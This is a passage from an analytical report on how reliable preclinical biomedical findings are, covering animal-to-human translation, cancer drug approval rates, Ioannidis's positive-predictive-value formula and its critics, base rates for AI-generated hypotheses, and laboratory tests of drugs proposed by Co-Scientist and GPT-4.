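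The 5% depends heavily on which diseases the reviews covered. Of the 281 treatments, 166 were for circulatory disease, including stroke, and only about 1% of those were approved. The rate among the other 115 was roughly 10%. For cancer it was 20%, but that was 3 of 15 treatments, so one approval more or fewer would change the rate by nearly seven points.

The sample may also make animal research look more successful than it is. Ineichen and colleagues found their treatments through reviews about translation, and they suspect that scientists more often write such reviews in fields where a treatment has already reached patients. They also found 49 treatments whose first human study came before the first published animal study, so the animal work can't have justified the first trial.

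The success rate also depends on what counts as an approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers 1,257 studies of acute injury in small rodents, of which 20% had led to human trials. Among 83 drug treatments with a known outcome, regulators had approved 3 as new drugs for the use tested in the animals, 4 more with caveats, and 29 for a different use. The success rate is therefore 4% if only the first 3 count and 43% if all 36 do.

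### How 86% and 5% can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, based on 62 treatments with at least five published animal studies each. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

The 86% is the share of clinical studies that were positive divided by the share of animal studies that were positive, pooled across treatments. (The methods section describes the division the other way round, but the animal studies were positive more often, so a pooled ratio below 1 makes sense only in this order.) This ratio doesn't measure how often results agree. If 20% of a treatment's animal studies and 20% of its human studies were positive, the ratio would be 100%, even though the treatment failed in four out of five studies.

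Many readers took the 86% figure as a rate of agreement between animal and human results, which the calculation does not support. Fierce Biotech's *Despite high concordance and initial translation, why do animal studies rarely lead to approvals?* reported that positive outcomes in animals and people aligned about 86% of the time. Magee (2024), writing for Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal experiments, took the figure to mean that 86% of positive animal results had led to positive human ones.

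The 86% agreement rate could be accurate even though only 5% of treatments were approved, because the two figures cover different treatments and outcomes. Half of the treatments were never tested in people, so the agreement rate excludes them. For the rest, Ineichen and colleagues accepted any type of clinical study, including small ones without a control group, and any outcome. They also relied on each study's own conclusion, which can be too generous. Approval requires much stronger evidence. *Animal to human translation* gives an older example of the same pattern. Of the promising treatments described in 101 articles based on animal data, only 16 went into clinical trials, but 12 of those had a positive result.

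#### What the critics make of the 5%

Ineichen and colleagues offer two explanations for the low approval rate. Trials and regulators may be so strict that they reject useful treatments, or weak animal studies and weak early trials may both make ineffective treatments look promising until better trials test them. They favour the second explanation, partly because treatments dropped out as the studies became more rigorous.

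In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge argued that the steep drop from 40% of treatments reaching randomised trials to 5% reaching approval may have little to do with animal models, since those treatments had already reached people. Newer treatments can overtake one that is in trials, and trials are expensive. Jordi Gracia-Sancho, who studies liver disease, urged caution because the analysis drew on published reviews and may reflect their authors' biases.

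Sueur, who favours replacing animals with other methods, agrees that commercial and manufacturing problems contribute to the 5%, but counts a drug that proves useless or toxic in people as a failure of the animal model, because the animal results had suggested otherwise. Sueur also argues that better laboratory practice won't close the gap, because effects in animals shrink when experiments are more rigorous. That argument is weak because effects would also shrink if poor methods had inflated the earlier results. If a drug has a small effect in patients, a small effect in mice is a better forecast than a large one.

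### Cancer drugs from first human trial to approval

The data sets for cancer drugs are larger and start at the first trial in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase II trials look for signs of benefit, and Phase III trials compare the drug with existing care in many patients. Published success rates from Phase I to approval range from about 3% to about 10%, largely because the studies count different things.

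Chancellor's white paper and *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology* count development programmes, each of which pairs one drug with one disease. *Clinical development of new drugs for adults and children with cancer, 2010-2020* (Arfè, Narang and colleagues, 2023) and *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* count drugs instead.

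| Source | What it counts | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | Cancer programmes, using phase results from 2014 to 2023 | 4.7% |
| *Estimating clinical trial success rates* | 24,448 cancer programmes, 2005 to 2018 | 3.3% |
| Arfè and colleagues | 572 new cancer drugs first given to people in 2010–2015 | 10.4% within ten years |
| *A cross-sectional study* | 261 first-in-human cancer trials in the US, 2007 to 2017 | 10.3% so far |

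The success rate depends on whether drugs or programmes are counted. Suppose companies try ten drugs in four cancers each, which makes 40 programmes. If regulators approve one of the drugs for two cancers, the success rate is 10% per drug but 5% per programme. A funder deciding whether to back a KX7 drug for pancreatic cancer alone should start from the programme rate. An investor who would accept approval for any cancer could use the drug rate.

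Chancellor's figures come from multiplying the success rates of the four stages, not from following a single group of drugs through all of them. For all diseases together, the share of programmes entering each stage that passed it was 47.3% for Phase I, 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for the regulator's review, which gives 6.7% overall. Arfè and colleagues followed a single group of 572 drugs. By the end of 2020, after eight years on average, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 39 of them, or 6.8%. The 10.4% is an estimate that allows for drugs with less than ten years of follow-up, and its confidence interval runs from 6.6% to 14.1%. The 10.3% in the last row could still rise, since 87% of those drugs were still in development or had an unknown status.

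Rates for a single year are less dependable. The data company IQVIA put its combined success rate for cancer at 4% in 2022 and 10% in 2023, according to Business Wire, but drug development can't have improved that much in a year. Some of the sources also have commercial interests. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells the database behind the 4.7%, and the white paper advertises a tool for calculating such rates.

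These figures exclude drugs that failed before their first human trial. Errington (2024), in *Building reproducible bridges to cross the "valley of death"*, describes the failure rate before that point as unknown. When the KX7 laboratory has only a positive result in cells, the chance of an approved drug is lower than any rate in the table by an unknown amount.

### Human genetic support

Drug targets with human genetic support have better prospects than average, and drug developers value this support. It is evidence that people with a different version of the target's gene have a different risk of the disease. People born with a weakened PCSK9 gene, for example, have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and regulators later approved drugs that block the PCSK9 protein. This evidence comes from people instead of mice. A gene variant is also present from birth, so the disease cannot have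 caused it, whereas the disease could have caused the high KX7 levels in patients who died sooner.

Comparisons of past drug programmes have generally found that drugs are approved more often when genetic evidence supports their targets. In cancer, the useful genetic evidence often comes from mutations in the tumour. Two of the drugs that Arfè and colleagues followed, larotrectinib and entrectinib, treat solid tumours in which an NTRK gene has fused with another gene. Larotrectinib entered trials in 2014, and the FDA approved it in 2018. These examples were picked after the drugs had succeeded, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how much genetic support helps.

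Genetic support raises the base rate before any new experiment. If it doubled the odds of approval for a cancer programme (an illustrative figure), Chancellor's 4.7% would become about 9%. That would be a large gain for a company with 50 programmes, but any single programme would still probably fail.

Researchers have looked for other features that predict success. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that gathers and analyses biomedical evidence. The developers used these agents to study 55,984 clinical trials and found that a target's specificity to certain cell types was linked to both the progress of its drugs and their rate of side effects. The study looked back at trials that companies had chosen to run, so the link may partly reflect those choices. Before relying on such a feature, an overseer would want to see it predict the results of unfinished trials.

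### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

The most recent figures on AI-discovered drugs come from IQVIA. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares programmes at small drug companies that used AI with similar programmes that did not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, well above the rate for the others. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to compare. Roland describes the sample as relatively small but does not give its size. IQVIA checked that each company had used AI, but it also sells data and research services to the drug industry.

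An earlier analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found much the same pattern. As *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises it, 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials in 2023. Close to 90% of those that completed Phase I succeeded, compared with a historical 40–65%. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is near the usual rate, but that figure rests on very few results because most of the molecules were still in trials. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and that "AI-discovered" could mean anything from AI help with one step to a drug designed by AI throughout.

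A plausible explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at choosing targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* makes this case because Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Roland's breakdown is consistent with this explanation. The largest share of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, and fewer used it to find the target. So these success rates are weak evidence about a target like KX7, which an AI system proposed.

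The Phase I advantage may also have other causes. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry less likely to cause safety problems. Companies also differ in how readily they stop a drug, so a high Phase I success rate can reflect either good drugs or lenient decisions. Chancellor reports that the industry's Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, as companies began looking for signs of benefit earlier and dropping weak drugs sooner.

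Roland replies that lenient decisions would have lowered the Phase II success rate, and that it did not fall. If that holds up, the Phase I gain is worth having even without better targets. Raising the Phase I success rate in Chancellor's calculation from 47.3% to 75%, with the later stages unchanged, would increase the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to about 11%.

### Which failures could better laboratory work prevent?

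Some clinical failures start with an unsound laboratory result. Errington points out that the ALS drug candidates that fell short when an institute retested them in mice also failed in people. Repeating the mouse experiments first could have spared patients from taking part in trials with little chance of success.

One of the reviews that Ineichen and colleagues collected followed 37 stroke treatments through 209 animal studies, 75 early trials and 50 Phase III trials. The treatments' benefit shrank between the animal studies and the early trials, and shrank again in Phase III. The reviewers blamed a lack of randomisation and blinding in the animal studies, differences in the outcomes measured, and studies that were too small. Safeguards such as randomisation and blinding remain rare, or at least rarely reported. According to figures cited in *Improving Laboratory-Based Cancer Drug Discovery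 Study Designs for Better Research Translations*, about 30% of preclinical papers report randomisation, 20% report blinding and 10% report a sample-size calculation.

It is harder to show that poor methods cause the later failures. In *Phase 2 Clinical trial success*, Hogue, Zelinsky and colleagues compared 70 animal studies that preceded 24 clinical trials. They found signs that statistical mistakes were more common in the studies that preceded failed trials, but only 8 of the 24 trials failed, too few to settle the question.

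Other failures come from gaps in knowledge. More careful mouse experiments would not have revealed natalizumab's side effect, and discovering it taught doctors something about the drug. A failed trial can also teach researchers about the disease. Vixarelimab, an antibody tested against the bowel disease ulcerative colitis, had limited success, and the Virtual Biotech's analysis suggests that other signals in the body may have the same effect as the one the drug blocks. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it, and if it is right, they would know to block several signals at once.

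A failed trial is evidence against an idea only if it tested the idea fairly. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* describes trials that may have been too small to detect a real benefit, and others that treated patients too late for the drug to help. If a KX7 trial failed, its sponsor would need to know whether the drug had reached the tumours and blocked the protein there. If it had not, the target might still be good. Failures of several kinds of drug would be stronger evidence against the target, because poor design is less likely to explain them all. Companies have tried to block IGF-1R, a growth-factor receptor, with small molecules, antibodies and cell therapy, and *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* uses these drugs as its example of expensive failure in cancer.

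Nobody has a good estimate of how many failures better laboratory work would prevent. The 77% that Filipova and colleagues class as biological includes both unsound mouse results and sound ones that did not carry over to people. Some failures are also worth accepting. Chancellor points out that companies running only programmes designed to succeed would develop nothing but close copies of existing drugs. Errington wants more failures to happen in the laboratory, before patients are involved.

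Companies often do not share what they learn when a drug stalls. Of the 572 cancer drugs that Arfè and colleagues followed, 184 had stalled after a combined 275 trials. The database did not record why, and companies can stop work on a drug without publishing their reasons or the trial data. Another team could then spend years on the same target without learning that it had already failed in patients.

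## How likely is a positive preclinical result to be true?

The head of the KX7 laboratory has one positive result and wants to know how likely it is to be true. The worked example of 1,000 targets gave a probability of 64%, but it assumed good laboratory practice. In 2005 Ioannidis published a formula with an extra term that accounts for poorer practice.

### Ioannidis's formula

Let R be the odds that a tested hypothesis is true, α the false-positive rate, and β the chance that an experiment misses a real effect, so that power is 1 − β. Without bias, the positive predictive value (PPV) is:

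PPV = R(1 − β) / [R(1 − β) + α]

For the 1,000 targets, R is 100/900, or 1/9. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the formula gives the same 64% as the table.

Ioannidis then adds bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. Somebody might leave out a dish of cells that grew too well, or measure growth on three different days and report only the best one. The formula becomes:

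PPV = R(1 − β + uβ) / [R(1 − β + uβ) + α + u(1 − α)]

In the KX7 example, 875 targets tested negative, of which 20 were real and 855 were false. If the bias, u, is 10%, the laboratory also reports 2 of those 20 and about 86 of those 855 as positive. It then has 82 true positives and about 131 false ones, and the PPV falls from 64% to 39%. If u is 30%, the PPV falls to 22%.

Larger experiments can't remove the effect of bias. In a later reply to critics, Ioannidis pointed out that as α and β shrink towards zero, the PPV approaches R/(R + u), so it exceeds 50% only if u is smaller than R. With odds of 1/9 and a bias of 10%, the PPV would be only 53% even if α and β were zero. If just 1% of an AI system's hypotheses were true, bias would have to be below about 1% for a positive result to be more likely true than false.

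The claim in the paper's title that most published findings are false came from putting assumed values into this formula. A well-run randomised trial with a 50% prior chance of being right and 10% bias has a PPV of 85%. A large exploratory study of disease in a population, with prior odds of 1 to 10 and 30% bias, has a PPV of 20%. For a search through thousands of genes, the PPV is close to 0.1%.

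### What the critics object to

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, accept that false findings are more common than many readers suspect, but deny that Ioannidis proved they are the majority. They note that the only study designs to reach a PPV of 50% in his 2005 paper are those whose hypotheses were given at least a 50% chance of being true beforehand. The other designs start with lower probabilities, and the bias term weakens the evidence so much that no result could raise them to 50%. A 10% bias cuts the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 16 to 5.7, and a 30% bias cuts it to 2.6. Goodman and Greenland argue that bias estimates with this much influence need firm evidence.

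They also object that the bias term, u, treats very different practices alike. Suppose a trial of a heart drug finds no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a strong effect on how well the heart pumps (p = 0.001). A report that emphasizes the second result may mislead readers about deaths, but the evidence on pumping is still good. Manipulating the data until the drug seems to prevent deaths is far worse, and probably much rarer. The bias term fits manipulation but exaggerates the harm of selective emphasis.

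Their other main complaint is that the formula counts every p-value of 0.05 or less as the same "positive" result, which throws away information. Goodman and Greenland calculated that, for a study with 80% power and no bias, a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, while a p-value of exactly 0.001 has a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 10%, the KX7 result would have a 23% chance of being true with the first p-value and a 92% chance with the second. The 64% is an average over all the significant results the laboratory might have got, so it is the wrong number to use once the head of the laboratory has seen the actual p-value.

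Ioannidis answered that the equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. He also argued that the estimates that included bias were closer than those that ignored it to the rates at which later studies had refuted earlier ones.

Goodman and Greenland seem to be right on a smaller point, that a single team's positive result is equally strong evidence however many other teams are studying the same question. Ioannidis had argued that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams are, but he calculated the probability that a hypothesis is true given only that *at least one* team got a positive result. With enough teams, one of them will get a positive result whether or not the hypothesis is true. His calculation still applies to an overseer who sees one positive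 study and none of the negative ones.

A different objection is that hypotheses aren't simply true or false. Blocking KX7 might slow tumour cells by 50%, 5% or 0.5%, and a formula that treats each hypothesis as either true or false ignores these differences. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) simulated thousands of experiments in which the true effects followed various smooth distributions, and counted an effect as true if it was larger than half a standard deviation. The PPV fell from 85% to 76% for the well-run trial when most effects were small, and from 20% to 17% for the exploratory population study.

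So Ioannidis's conclusions still hold after this change, and the problem is slightly worse when power is high. A high-powered study detects real effects that are too small to matter, and researchers publish them as discoveries. An AI system searching a database of a million patients would find many such effects. Neves and colleagues also found that low power, bias and a scarcity of large effects lead researchers to overstate the effects they find, by a median factor of 15 in the worst cases.

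None of these critics disputes the arithmetic. Ioannidis called the two sides' methods "practically identical", and they disagree mostly about which base rate and how much bias to assume. Goodman and Greenland recommended estimating both from data, one field or question at a time, and the replication project provides some of that data for preclinical cancer research.

### Preclinical research as a diagnostic test

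Kane and Kimmelman compare preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic machine. Laboratories test hypotheses about treatments, and the promising ones are published in prominent journals. Like a medical test, this process has a *sensitivity*, the share of true hypotheses it passes, and a *specificity*, the share of false ones it rejects. A positive result means that experts consider a hypothesis worth pursuing, usually because several experiments in one paper support it, so it is stronger evidence than one significant result in one dish of cells.

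Kane and Kimmelman estimated the positive predictive value (PPV) of preclinical research, meaning the share of positive results that are true, from *eLife* editors' verdicts on the 17 completed replication studies. Five studies reproduced important parts of the original paper, four did not, six had mixed results, and two were uninterpretable. They assumed that half of the mixed cases would hold up if repeated again, which brings the successes to eight out of 17, or 47%.

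They think this is probably too generous, because laboratories that doubted their own results may have been less willing to help. For a lower bound, they borrowed a rule from clinical trials, where analysts still count patients who drop out. If all the unfinished replications had failed, 8 of the 50 papers originally planned would have replicated, or 16%. That assumption is very harsh, because the team abandoned many experiments over cost, which has little to do with whether the findings were true. The 16% works as a lower bound, but 47% seems the better single estimate.

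Either figure leads to a likelihood ratio once somebody assumes a base rate. The rule for updating the odds on KX7 was Bayes' theorem written in terms of odds, and it can be turned round:

likelihood ratio = odds after the study / odds before the study

A positive predictive value (PPV) of 47% means odds of 47 to 53, or 0.89. Kane and Kimmelman assume a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Dividing 0.89 by 1/9 gives a likelihood ratio of about 8, so preclinical research is about eight times as likely to give a positive result for a true hypothesis as for a false one. With a PPV of 16%, the ratio is only about 1.7, which is hardly better than no test.

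They also assume that 99% of the hypotheses the machine rejects are false. Nobody has measured this figure, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. It only affects how the machine's errors split between false positives and false negatives. With a PPV of 47%, it implies a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%. With a PPV of 16%, specificity drops to about 44%, so the machine would pass more than half of the false hypotheses.

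The base rate matters much more. If 30% of the hypotheses were true, the odds before the study were 0.43, and a PPV of 47% implies a likelihood ratio of only about 2. In that case, experiments, peer review and prominent publication would together have raised the average hypothesis's probability of being true from 30% to 47%. For a given PPV, a higher base rate means that the experiments contributed less.

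#### Bad luck or bad experiments?

The same trade-off is behind a dispute among philosophers of science. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, argues that a high rate of failed replications is compatible with high-quality science, because a field that tests mostly false hypotheses will produce many false positives however carefully it works. Even clean experiments with a likelihood ratio of 16 would give a PPV of 47% if about 5% of the hypotheses were true. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, replies that this explanation is incomplete.

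The cancer project's effect sizes support Autzen. If about half of the 97 positive effects were real and the original teams had measured them accurately, about half of the real ones, or roughly a quarter of the total, should have been larger when repeated. Only 3 of the 97 were. A low base rate can explain why many effects vanished, but not why nearly all the surviving ones shrank. Those must have shrunk because the original experiments were too small or reported too selectively.

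### A cross-check from the significance rates

The 47% figure is based on editors' verdicts about 17 papers and a guess about the six mixed ones. The calculation below, which is original to this report, is a rough check using different data from the same project, the share of replications that reached significance.

Of the positive effects, 43% were significant again in the original direction, against the 87% or so that Errington and colleagues expected if the original results were accurate. If an effect did not exist at all, chance would still make 2.5% of replications significant in the original direction, because half of the usual 5% of false positives point each way. If a share s of the effects are real, then:

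0.87s + 0.025(1 − s) = 0.43

This gives s = 0.48, so by this estimate about 48% of the effects were real, which is very close to Kane and Kimmelman's 47%. The agreement is partly luck, because the confidence interval on the 43% runs from 25% to 62%, and putting those limits into the equation gives a range of 27% to 70%.

The equation also counts an effect as real only if it is as large as the original paper reported. Smaller real effects would be harder to detect. If the replications had only a 60% chance of detecting real effects, the same 43% success rate would mean that about 70% of the original effects were real. So 48% may be too low an estimate of how many effects are real, but it is a more reasonable estimate of how many are about as large as published.

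Seven of the 97 replications (7%) were significant in the opposite direction from the original result. If 52% of the effects were false and chance reversed 2.5% of those, there should have been about one reversal. Even if all 97 effects had been false, chance would have produced only two or three. Something other than chance must have affected some of the results.

Several effects often came from one experiment, so a few experiments that went wrong could explain all seven reversals. Some real effects may also reverse under different conditions, such as in another cell line. The simple model allows for neither possibility, because it assumes that real effects always point the same way and false ones are pure noise. If whatever caused the reversals also produced an equal number of false confirmations, only 36% of the replications would be genuine successes, and the share of real effects would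 drop from 48% to about 41%.

### From base rate to belief

Suppose that a positive paper about an AI-generated target has the likelihood ratio of 8 that Kane and Kimmelman derived. How confident an overseer should be in the result then depends on what share of the system's hypotheses were true to begin with. The table also shows the effect of a second, independent laboratory repeating the experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A success multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 16 (0.80/0.05), and a failure multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.20/0.95).

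| Base rate | After a positive paper | Then a successful replication | Or a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 56% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 87% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% | 93% | 16% |
| 30% | 77% | 98% | 42% |

After one positive paper, the probability that the finding is true ranges from 7% to 77%, depending on the share of tested ideas that are true, which nobody has measured. A successful replication narrows the range considerably because it is strong evidence and multiplies the odds by the same factor in every row. In the 1% row, the replicated finding is still only slightly more likely to be true than false. An overseer who suspects that a system proposes mostly wrong ideas would want a third experiment before spending much money.

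The likelihood ratio of 8 is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that 10% of human hypotheses are true. If the true ratio is 2, a positive paper raises a hypothesis's probability of being true from 10% to only 18%, and a successful replication then raises it to 78%.

The replication column is also optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes 80% power, but many real effects are smaller than published, which makes power lower. In the earlier example, four mice per group gave about 22% power to detect an effect of one standard deviation. At that power, a successful replication would raise a 47% finding to about 80% instead of 93%, and a failure would lower it only to about 42%, so neither result would settle much. Second, the column assumes that the second laboratory's mistakes are independent of the first's, but two checks run by the same AI model may share mistakes.

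Overseers also need to know how many replications people attempted. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculated that, at base-rate odds of 1 to 10 and 80% power, a hypothesis has about a 90% chance of being true if we know only that at least three of ten studies were positive. If there were only three studies and all were positive, the same calculation gives a chance above 99%. The calculation assumes no bias, and they warn that people often count loosely related supporting evidence as replication when nobody has re-examined the same finding in the same way.

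### Which base rate suits an AI-generated hypothesis?

A base rate could come from published high-impact papers, untested ideas in the same field, or the AI system's own record. Choosing among these means choosing a *reference class*, statisticians' term for the group of cases that a new case is supposed to resemble.

#### Published papers

The 47% replication rate for published cancer findings is a probability after testing. Human scientists came up with hypotheses, discarded most of them, ran several experiments on the rest and got the best results past reviewers. A new hypothesis from an AI system has not been through this testing and selection. Using 47% as its base rate would count evidence from experiments that nobody has done yet, and a single positive result with a likelihood ratio of 8 would then seem to raise the probability to 88%.

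The human rate also doesn't carry over to AI findings that have already tested positive. Suppose a laboratory tests human and AI hypotheses in the same way, with a likelihood ratio of 8 for both. If 10% of the human ideas are true, 47% of their positive results will be true. If 1% of the AI's ideas are true, the figure is 7%. If an AI system had unusually good ideas, the human rate would instead understate how many of its positive results are true.

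AI-generated findings are unlikely to be tested in the same way as published preclinical findings. An automated laboratory might record every run, which would leave less room for bias, or an AI system might try hundreds of analyses and report only the one that worked. The published replication rate is better evidence about the testing process than about anyone's new ideas.

#### Untested ideas in the field

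The starting probability for an untested hypothesis should be the share of similar untested hypotheses that are true. Ioannidis recommended that researchers consider this share before running an experiment. He suggested that the wider field could offer some guidance but admitted that the estimates would be considerably subjective. Kane and Kimmelman, for example, used 10%, which they chose for simplicity and didn't measure.

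Plausible base rates vary enormously. Ioannidis gave an example in which about 10 of 100,000 gene variants were truly linked to schizophrenia, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With 60% power, a result that just reached significance would raise a variant's chance of being truly linked twelvefold, to only about 1 in 800. If an AI system found KX7 by scanning every human gene for a link to survival, the base rate may be closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 10%. If the system started from a well-understood pathway and proposed the next protein along, 10% or more could be reasonable. Overseers therefore need to know how the system arrived at a hypothesis as well as what the hypothesis is.

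We can't tell from the field's replication rate whether an AI system would do better or worse than average. It might do better because it has read more papers than any person, or worse because it proposes ideas that specialists would have dismissed.

#### The system's own record

A large enough and unbiased record of how a system's earlier hypotheses turned out would show how likely its next one is to be true before testing. A small record gives only a rough estimate. Suppose that laboratories have thoroughly tested ten of a system's hypotheses and three proved true. The 95% confidence interval on that 30% runs from roughly 7% to 65%. After one positive experiment with a likelihood ratio of 16, the next hypothesis could be anywhere from about 53% to 97% likely to be true.

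An overseer can combine a system's short record with the field's 10% rate. Trusting that rate about as much as ten tests means counting it as one success in ten. Adding the system's three successes in ten gives four in twenty, or 20%. If the system later reached 30 successes in 100, the combined figure would be 31 in 110, or 28%, and the original guess would hardly matter. This only works if the new hypothesis resembles the old ones. A record of finding new uses for approved drugs is little help in predicting a system's success with a new pancreatic cancer target, and a record from one version of the underlying model may not apply to the next version at all.

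#### Does a single hypothesis have a base rate?

Some philosophers and statisticians reject this approach. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, argue that the positive predictive value is irrelevant to judging a statistical test and distracts from the evidence. In lecture slides, Mayo (2019) compares the calculation to drawing a hypothesis at random from an urn. If half the hypotheses in the urn are true, a random draw has a 50% chance of being true. On Mayo's view of probability, this does not mean that a particular hypothesis about a blood-pressure drug has a 50% chance of being true.

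Mayo also gives the example of Isaac, a student who passes demanding tests of readiness for college. Only one student in a thousand in his town is ready, so by the formula he probably isn't ready either, despite his scores. A student with the same scores from a more successful town would easily be judged ready. Mayo thinks it is wrong to judge Isaac by his neighbours rather than by how hard the tests were, and that scientists should likewise ask how severely they have tested the hypothesis itself.

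This objection is weakest when an overseer knows almost nothing about a hypothesis except where it came from. A laboratory head who receives KX7 in a list of 1,000 targets is close to picking a target at random, and a funder setting a policy for the entire list needs to know how many of the positives will be false. Ignoring the base rate in these cases would waste a lot of money.

The case for departing from the list's average is stronger when there is specific evidence about KX7. If people born with a weakened KX7 gene rarely get pancreatic cancer, KX7 no longer resembles the other 999 targets, and an overseer can use a higher base rate. But the overseer should decide what would count as a good reason for raising it before seeing the laboratory result. Otherwise they could too easily pick a reference class that makes an exciting finding look likely.

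Mayo is also right that a high PPV can hide poor testing. In a field where most hypotheses are true, even cherry-picked results will usually be correct. A developer could report that 80% of its system's confirmed targets were real when 75% of all the targets it tested were real, perhaps because the system mostly repeated well-supported ideas. The experiments would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which would make them almost worthless for checking a more original idea. An overseer should therefore ask for the base rate and the likelihood ratio separately.

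## How have AI-proposed biomedical hypotheses fared in the laboratory?

For most AI scientist systems, the laboratory evidence consists of a few small experiments, usually run by the developers or their collaborators. The best-documented experiments tested drugs on cells. Several of these drugs worked, but it is often unclear how many of the systems' other ideas failed or went untested.

### Cancer drugs tested on cells

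Google's Co-Scientist is a set of AI agents built on Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks the hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used it to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses across 34 types of cancer. They chose acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, for laboratory tests.

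Oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates for leukaemia, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. It halved growth at doses as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and needed a much higher dose to do so in a non-cancerous line. But doctors had already tried binimetinib in a Phase II trial, where it did little for heavily treated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. The experiment can't show whether that would work better, because it tested the drug only on cells.

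Gottweis and colleagues then gave the system a harder task, asking for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia line, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-cancerous line. In two of the other three leukaemia lines it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so it was less potent against those cancer cells than against the non-cancerous ones. The other two drugs failed in the line least sensitive to KIRA6, so they might have done better in another line.

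The team also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, meaning that the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Five were synergistic in one cell line and three in the other. Two of the seven (29%) were synergistic in both lines and six (86%) in at least one, so the success rate depends on which criterion is used. According to Li, saying that Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments would be claim drift, since the evidence is limited to selected drugs in a few cell lines.

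In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for pairs of affordable drugs that would kill a common line of breast cancer cells and spare non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs, and the researchers tested all 12 in the laboratory. GPT-4 also chose four pairs for comparison, including two cancer treatments that should work and two negative controls that should have no effect.

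Each drug pair got a synergy score based on how much better it did than the stronger of its two drugs alone. Three of the 12 pairs (25%) scored higher than both of the cancer treatments used as controls, which is the result the paper emphasises. Five (42%) scored above zero, and nine (75%) scored higher than the weaker control, which itself scored below zero. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

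The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, and it proposed four more pairs, of which three scored above zero. They also retested three pairs from the first round. All three scored above zero again, but one that had favoured cancer cells over non-cancerous cells now did the reverse. They did not retest the highest-scoring pair from the first round, the antifungal itraconazole with the blood-pressure drug atenolol.

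GPT-4's explanation for that pair was wrong, although the pair's score may still be right. The explanation relied on itraconazole disrupting the cancer cells' membranes. The drug does this to fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make, as GPT-4 correctly answered when the researchers asked.

### Tests against a human's choices and a known answer

None of these cancer experiments included drugs chosen by a person working without the AI. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did include a small comparison of this kind, for the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. The researchers asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might depend on epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the genes' sequence. The system suggested three types of protein to block, and co-author Gary Peltz chose two others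 after reviewing the literature.

The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and drugs against Peltz's two targets did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the AI chose better, because if two of the five targets work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time.

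Earlier research had also supported one of Peltz's targets, since blocking it reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Either the mice or the organoids could be worse at predicting how patients would respond. The organoids lack immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases, so a treatment that worked through immune cells would fail in them.

In its third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes between bacteria reach so many species. A research group had found the answer but not yet published it. Given the question and a little background, Co-Scientist took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the group's main finding. It proposed that the DNA uses tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to enter a wider range of hosts.

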